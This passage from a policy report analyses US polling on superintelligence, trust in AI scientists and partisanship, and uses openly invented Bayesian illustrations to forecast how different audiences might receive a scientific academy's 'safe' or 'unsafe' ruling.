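|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and unanimous | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Includes opponents, some of whom dissent | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Includes opponents and is unanimous | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The committee with dissenters persuades the suspicious listener more than the like-minded committee does, and the trusting listener less. With these invented numbers, it raises the average belief only if more than about 55% of the public is suspicious. But it also narrows the gap between the two listeners' beliefs from 37 points to less than 8.

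An academy that wanted as many people as possible to believe its ruling might prefer a like-minded committee, while one that wanted the two parties to believe it about equally would accept some dissent. Including critics would probably make the ruling less persuasive, since experiments have found that visible disagreement among scientists weakens their message. It would win over suspicious people only if they noticed who was on the committee and thought better of it as a result, which nobody has measured.

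## Would people believe an academy's ruling on superintelligence?

Polls find that most Americans already worry about superintelligence and that people trust AI experts much less than other scientists. An "unsafe" ruling would therefore roughly match what most Americans expect, while a "safe" ruling would have to change their minds and would rest on the judgment of those experts. These predictions are inferences, because the polls ask about AI in general terms, not about an academy's verdict.

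### What Americans want done about superintelligence

The most quoted figure comes from the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching them through text messages and a panel. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% either opposed ever developing "superhuman AI" or wanted development to wait until someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and kept under control.

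The Future of Life Institute describes this result as support for waiting for "scientific agreement", both in Hardin's press release and in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But the firm's own report does not mention scientists when it describes this position. People could have held that position while expecting engineers, regulators or politicians to do the confirming.

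The 64% also combines two opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits it into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow development after confirmation. Some of the 30% may assume nobody can make superintelligence safe, and a "safe" ruling might change their minds. Others may object for moral reasons. In a separate survey about AI in general, 26% agreed that creating it is wrong regardless of the benefits.

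The institute also says that only 5% support the status quo, counting just those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counted 16% as "bought in" because it included people who would leave development to normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better.

Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. They then rated possible reasons not to build it. Two-thirds called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, but 23% called it a bad one. Few people can have meant that, so some probably misread the question. Other answers in the poll may contain similar mistakes.

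A single poll can't show that opinion is changing, though the AI Safety Newsletter took this one as confirmation that it was. A later poll doesn't help much because it asked a different question. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

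Pollsters without a stake in a ban also find widespread worry, but less support for stopping AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that supports regulation, found that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no rules. These polls are consistent with support for the Statement, since a person can want to keep today's AI products and still want nobody to build superintelligence.

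### Whom people trust to judge AI

An academy committee on superintelligence would need members who understand AI, and the public has doubts about such people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about scientists in general and "scientists studying AI" in surveys from November 2023 and February 2024. The figures are percentages of US adults.

| Answer | Scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|
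| They are competent | 70 | 49 |
| They are trustworthy | 59 | 28 |
| They share my values | 36 | 15 |
| They can overcome human and political biases | 42 | 21 |
| I have a great deal or a lot of trust in them to act in the best interest of people like me | 36 | 12 |

Low trust in AI scientists does not necessarily mean hostility, since many people may have no opinion of them. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that AI scientists scored an average of 2.97 for trustworthiness in February 2025, almost exactly the middle of a scale from 1 to 5.

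AI scientists did worst on the question of whether their work has unintended consequences, and 59% of Annenberg's respondents thought it does. This belief would make people less likely to believe a "safe" ruling but might make them more likely to believe an "unsafe" one. If people think AI scientists are reckless, a warning from them goes against the scientists' apparent inclination, and earlier experiments suggest that such a warning is unusually persuasive.

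The phrase "AI scientists" may also make people think of company engineers. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, university AI researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety, although one in five people trusted nobody. When asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, people most favored international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. This looks promising for an academy, which is a scientific organization, but the poll used general categories rather than naming an academy.

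Survey results differ on whether people trust companies or the government more. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Support for independent experts was consistent across parties. But in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 49% said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and only 16% said the companies should.

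The two results are compatible, because someone can think the government incompetent and still not want companies to overrule it. But Fathom's figure for companies looks high compared with a Bentley-Gallup poll, described by Semafor, in which only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

People might quickly suspect that the industry was behind a "safe" ruling. In Verasight's survey, only 9% thought the rules AI companies propose for themselves were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In the same survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems.

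An academy could refuse company money and keep company employees off its committee, but it would still need the companies' unreleased models and test results. Critics could say the companies had chosen what the committee saw. They could also search members' pasts for consulting fees, research grants or free computing time. A university professor with none of these ties would be easier to defend, but may know less about the newest systems.

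### How partisan AI is so far

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on how dangerous they think AI is. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found a 2-point gap between the parties in the share who consider AI very or extremely risky for society. Other 2026 surveys found wider gaps on some questions. They include the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, and an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The figures below are percentages.

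| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly | Rutgers | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | 76 | 64 | 12 |
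| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80 | 58 | 22 |

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about AI itself but disagree about how the country is handling it. Democrats have reason to be less satisfied while Donald Trump is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Trust in the federal health agencies shifted in a similar way, and a Democratic president might reverse the shift on AI.

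Views of AI scientists also divide much less along political lines than views of other scientists. In February 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on Walter and colleagues' five-point scale. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology explained 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists.

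But a gap can also shrink briefly while two groups change places. Walter and colleagues had found a larger ideological gap of 0.48 a year earlier. In Rutgers' surveys, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, so an 11-point gap had become a 12-point gap in the opposite direction, while overall public confidence barely changed. Other researchers might therefore have measured small gaps in 2025 because a reversal was under way. This is uncertain, because Rutgers did not use a random sample and asked about AI rather than the scientists who study it.

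Neither party has clearly become the party of AI safety. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats that same month, but among voters rather than all adults. The Statement's signatories also come from both sides. Besides Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Fortune (2025) mentions Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

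In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Politicians of both parties therefore got practice in criticizing AI, but the elections were not a vote on superintelligence.

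### How four audiences might take a ruling

Most of the experiments on consensus messages concerned climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, but there is some experimental evidence on AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The headlines did not report an academy's verdict, so the experiment shows only that a short warning can raise concern about AI.

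A forecast has to combine people's worry about AI with their trust in whoever issues the ruling. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The table treats the first group as worried and the second as enthusiastic. It gives two estimates of how many in each group would trust the academy, one based on the 77% of adults who have confidence in scientists and the other on the 28% who call AI scientists trustworthy.

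The beliefs come from the earlier Bayesian model, and all the probabilities are invented. Worried people start at a 0.30 chance that superintelligence is safe, and enthusiasts start at 0.70. Worried people who distrust the academy suspect it leans strongly towards "safe", while enthusiasts who distrust it suspect it leans strongly towards "unsafe".

| Audience | Share of adults if 77% trust the academy | Share if 28% do | Belief in safety after "safe" | Belief in safety after "unsafe" |
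|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried and trusting | 44% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Worried and distrustful | 13% | 41% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Enthusiastic and trusting | 32% | 12% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Enthusiastic and distrustful | 10% | 30% | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The shares are calculated as if worry about AI and trust in scientists were unrelated, which is nearly true. When Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much authority they give science, 53% of the lowest group and 48% of the highest thought AI very or extremely risky. Enthusiasm differed more, with 18% of the lowest group and 37% of the highest expecting AI to be mostly or extremely beneficial. Enthusiasts who distrust scientists are therefore probably rarer than the table suggests. The 28% figure also makes distrust look more common than it is, because many of the other 72% gave a neutral answer.

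People who worry about superintelligence but trust scientists would readily believe an "unsafe" ruling, though it would change their minds little. A "safe" ruling could change their minds more, as reassuring messages did in White and colleagues' experiment on a food additive and a vitamin. But worry about genetically modified food rose after the National Academies' reassuring report, probably because most people heard about it no more than once. Even people who believed a "safe" ruling might still want a ban, since a small remaining chance of catastrophe can outweigh a large benefit.

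Worried people who distrust scientists would be the hardest to reassure. They would probably assume that AI companies had bought a "safe" ruling, much as the National Autism Association blamed the Institute of Medicine's verdict on its wish to protect vaccination. They would probably accept an "unsafe" ruling, though, and might think better of the academy for it. Many of them may be Republicans, who trust scientists less than Democrats do but worry about AI almost as much. Politicians like Bannon, who dislike both experts and technology companies, could reach these voters better than scientists could.

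In the model, an "unsafe" ruling changes belief most among enthusiasts who trust scientists, lowering their belief that superintelligence is safe from 0.70 to 0.21. The real change would probably be much smaller. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, people who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead were unusually likely to work in technology, and such people may know enough to dispute the report. If the few committee members who had built advanced systems refused to sign, many enthusiasts would also notice and side with them.

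Enthusiasts who distrust scientists would tend to see an "unsafe" ruling as another attempt by experts to regulate something useful. The people in Bryson Gillette's poll who favored going ahead leaned Republican, so Republican leaders could easily encourage this reaction. A "safe" ruling would please these enthusiasts but only confirm what they already believed.

On this reasoning, more people would believe "unsafe" than "safe", mainly because more of them already expect danger. In the table, 13% to 41% of adults are likely to reject a "safe" ruling, and 10% to 30% are likely to reject an "unsafe" one. The forecast would be wrong if worry about AI were shallow. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say that AI's effects on the country would be equally positive and negative, 35% did so, and only 39% expected mostly negative effects. People with weak opinions are easier for both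 an academy and its opponents to persuade.

### What politicians and AI companies would do

An "unsafe" ruling would conflict with the president's position. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. He has already threatened the National Academies' funding over a single chapter on climate science. If he wanted to discredit an "unsafe" ruling, he could repeat the same complaints about bias, which many Republicans would already have heard.

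The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could make the problem worse by embracing the ruling. If they passed a ban based on it and Trump vetoed the ban, believing the academy would come to mean siding with the Democrats. A few prominent Republican supporters could help prevent this.

A "safe" ruling during Trump's presidency would face the opposite suspicion. Four in five Democrats think the government has regulated AI too little, and they could reasonably wonder whether an academy that depends on federal money felt free to say "unsafe". The academies' withdrawal of the climate chapter would make that suspicion harder to dismiss.

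The administration has also created a possible rival to an academy. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company could quote a favorable audit against an academy's warning, even though auditors who check a company's internal controls are not deciding whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

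The accord's name could cause confusion too. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If the term catches on, a headline saying that superintelligence is unsafe might sound like a verdict on the chatbots people use every day. Users who have had no trouble with them might think the academy was being silly. In every summary, an academy should probably describe the systems it means and say that it isn't judging existing products.

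AI companies might not oppose an "unsafe" ruling. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company's endorsement of a ruling against its own plans would normally be persuasive. But people who think the industry writes rules for its own benefit might suspect the leading companies of using the academy to hold back competitors.

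Companies and investors that stood to lose from a ban would have the money to fund rival experts, who could simply stress the uncertainty that any honest report would include.

### Whether AI can avoid what happened to climate change and vaccines

The best argument that AI is different starts with the lack of an established partisan divide. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, say that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, even though a president from their party opposes slowing it down. A ban on superintelligence would also require little of most people, who would not have to take an injection, pay more for fuel or give up anything they own. The obvious losers would be AI companies, which few people trust.

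Recent opinion about data centers supports this argument. Annenberg's surveys found that opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Republicans were evidently willing to turn against part of the AI industry without waiting for their president. However, a nearby data center can affect people's lives directly, whereas most people would learn about the dangers of superintelligence from experts and politicians.

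Vaccines once looked as safe from partisanship as AI does now. The parties divided over them only after governments used scientific advice to justify rules that many Republicans resented. Most AI polling so far has measured support for caution in general. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, but they agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

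A ruling would force people to choose between things they now say they want. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and they would have to postpone that hope if the ruling were "unsafe". A "safe" ruling would not help the 65% of adults in a CBS News poll (2026) who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some of these adults might express their opposition by disputing the science, as people have done with other unwelcome policies.

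The parties also disagree about some of the policy choices that would follow a ruling. Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China. In a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. A lasting ban on superintelligence would probably need an international agreement, so opponents of the ban could attack the agreement first and then the academy whose ruling justified it.

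The argument that AI is different describes the present better than the reply does, but the reply better predicts what would happen in the years after a ruling. If an academy ruled soon, more Republicans would probably be willing to listen to it than to climate scientists. That advantage could disappear quickly if one party built its policy on the ruling and the other campaigned against it.
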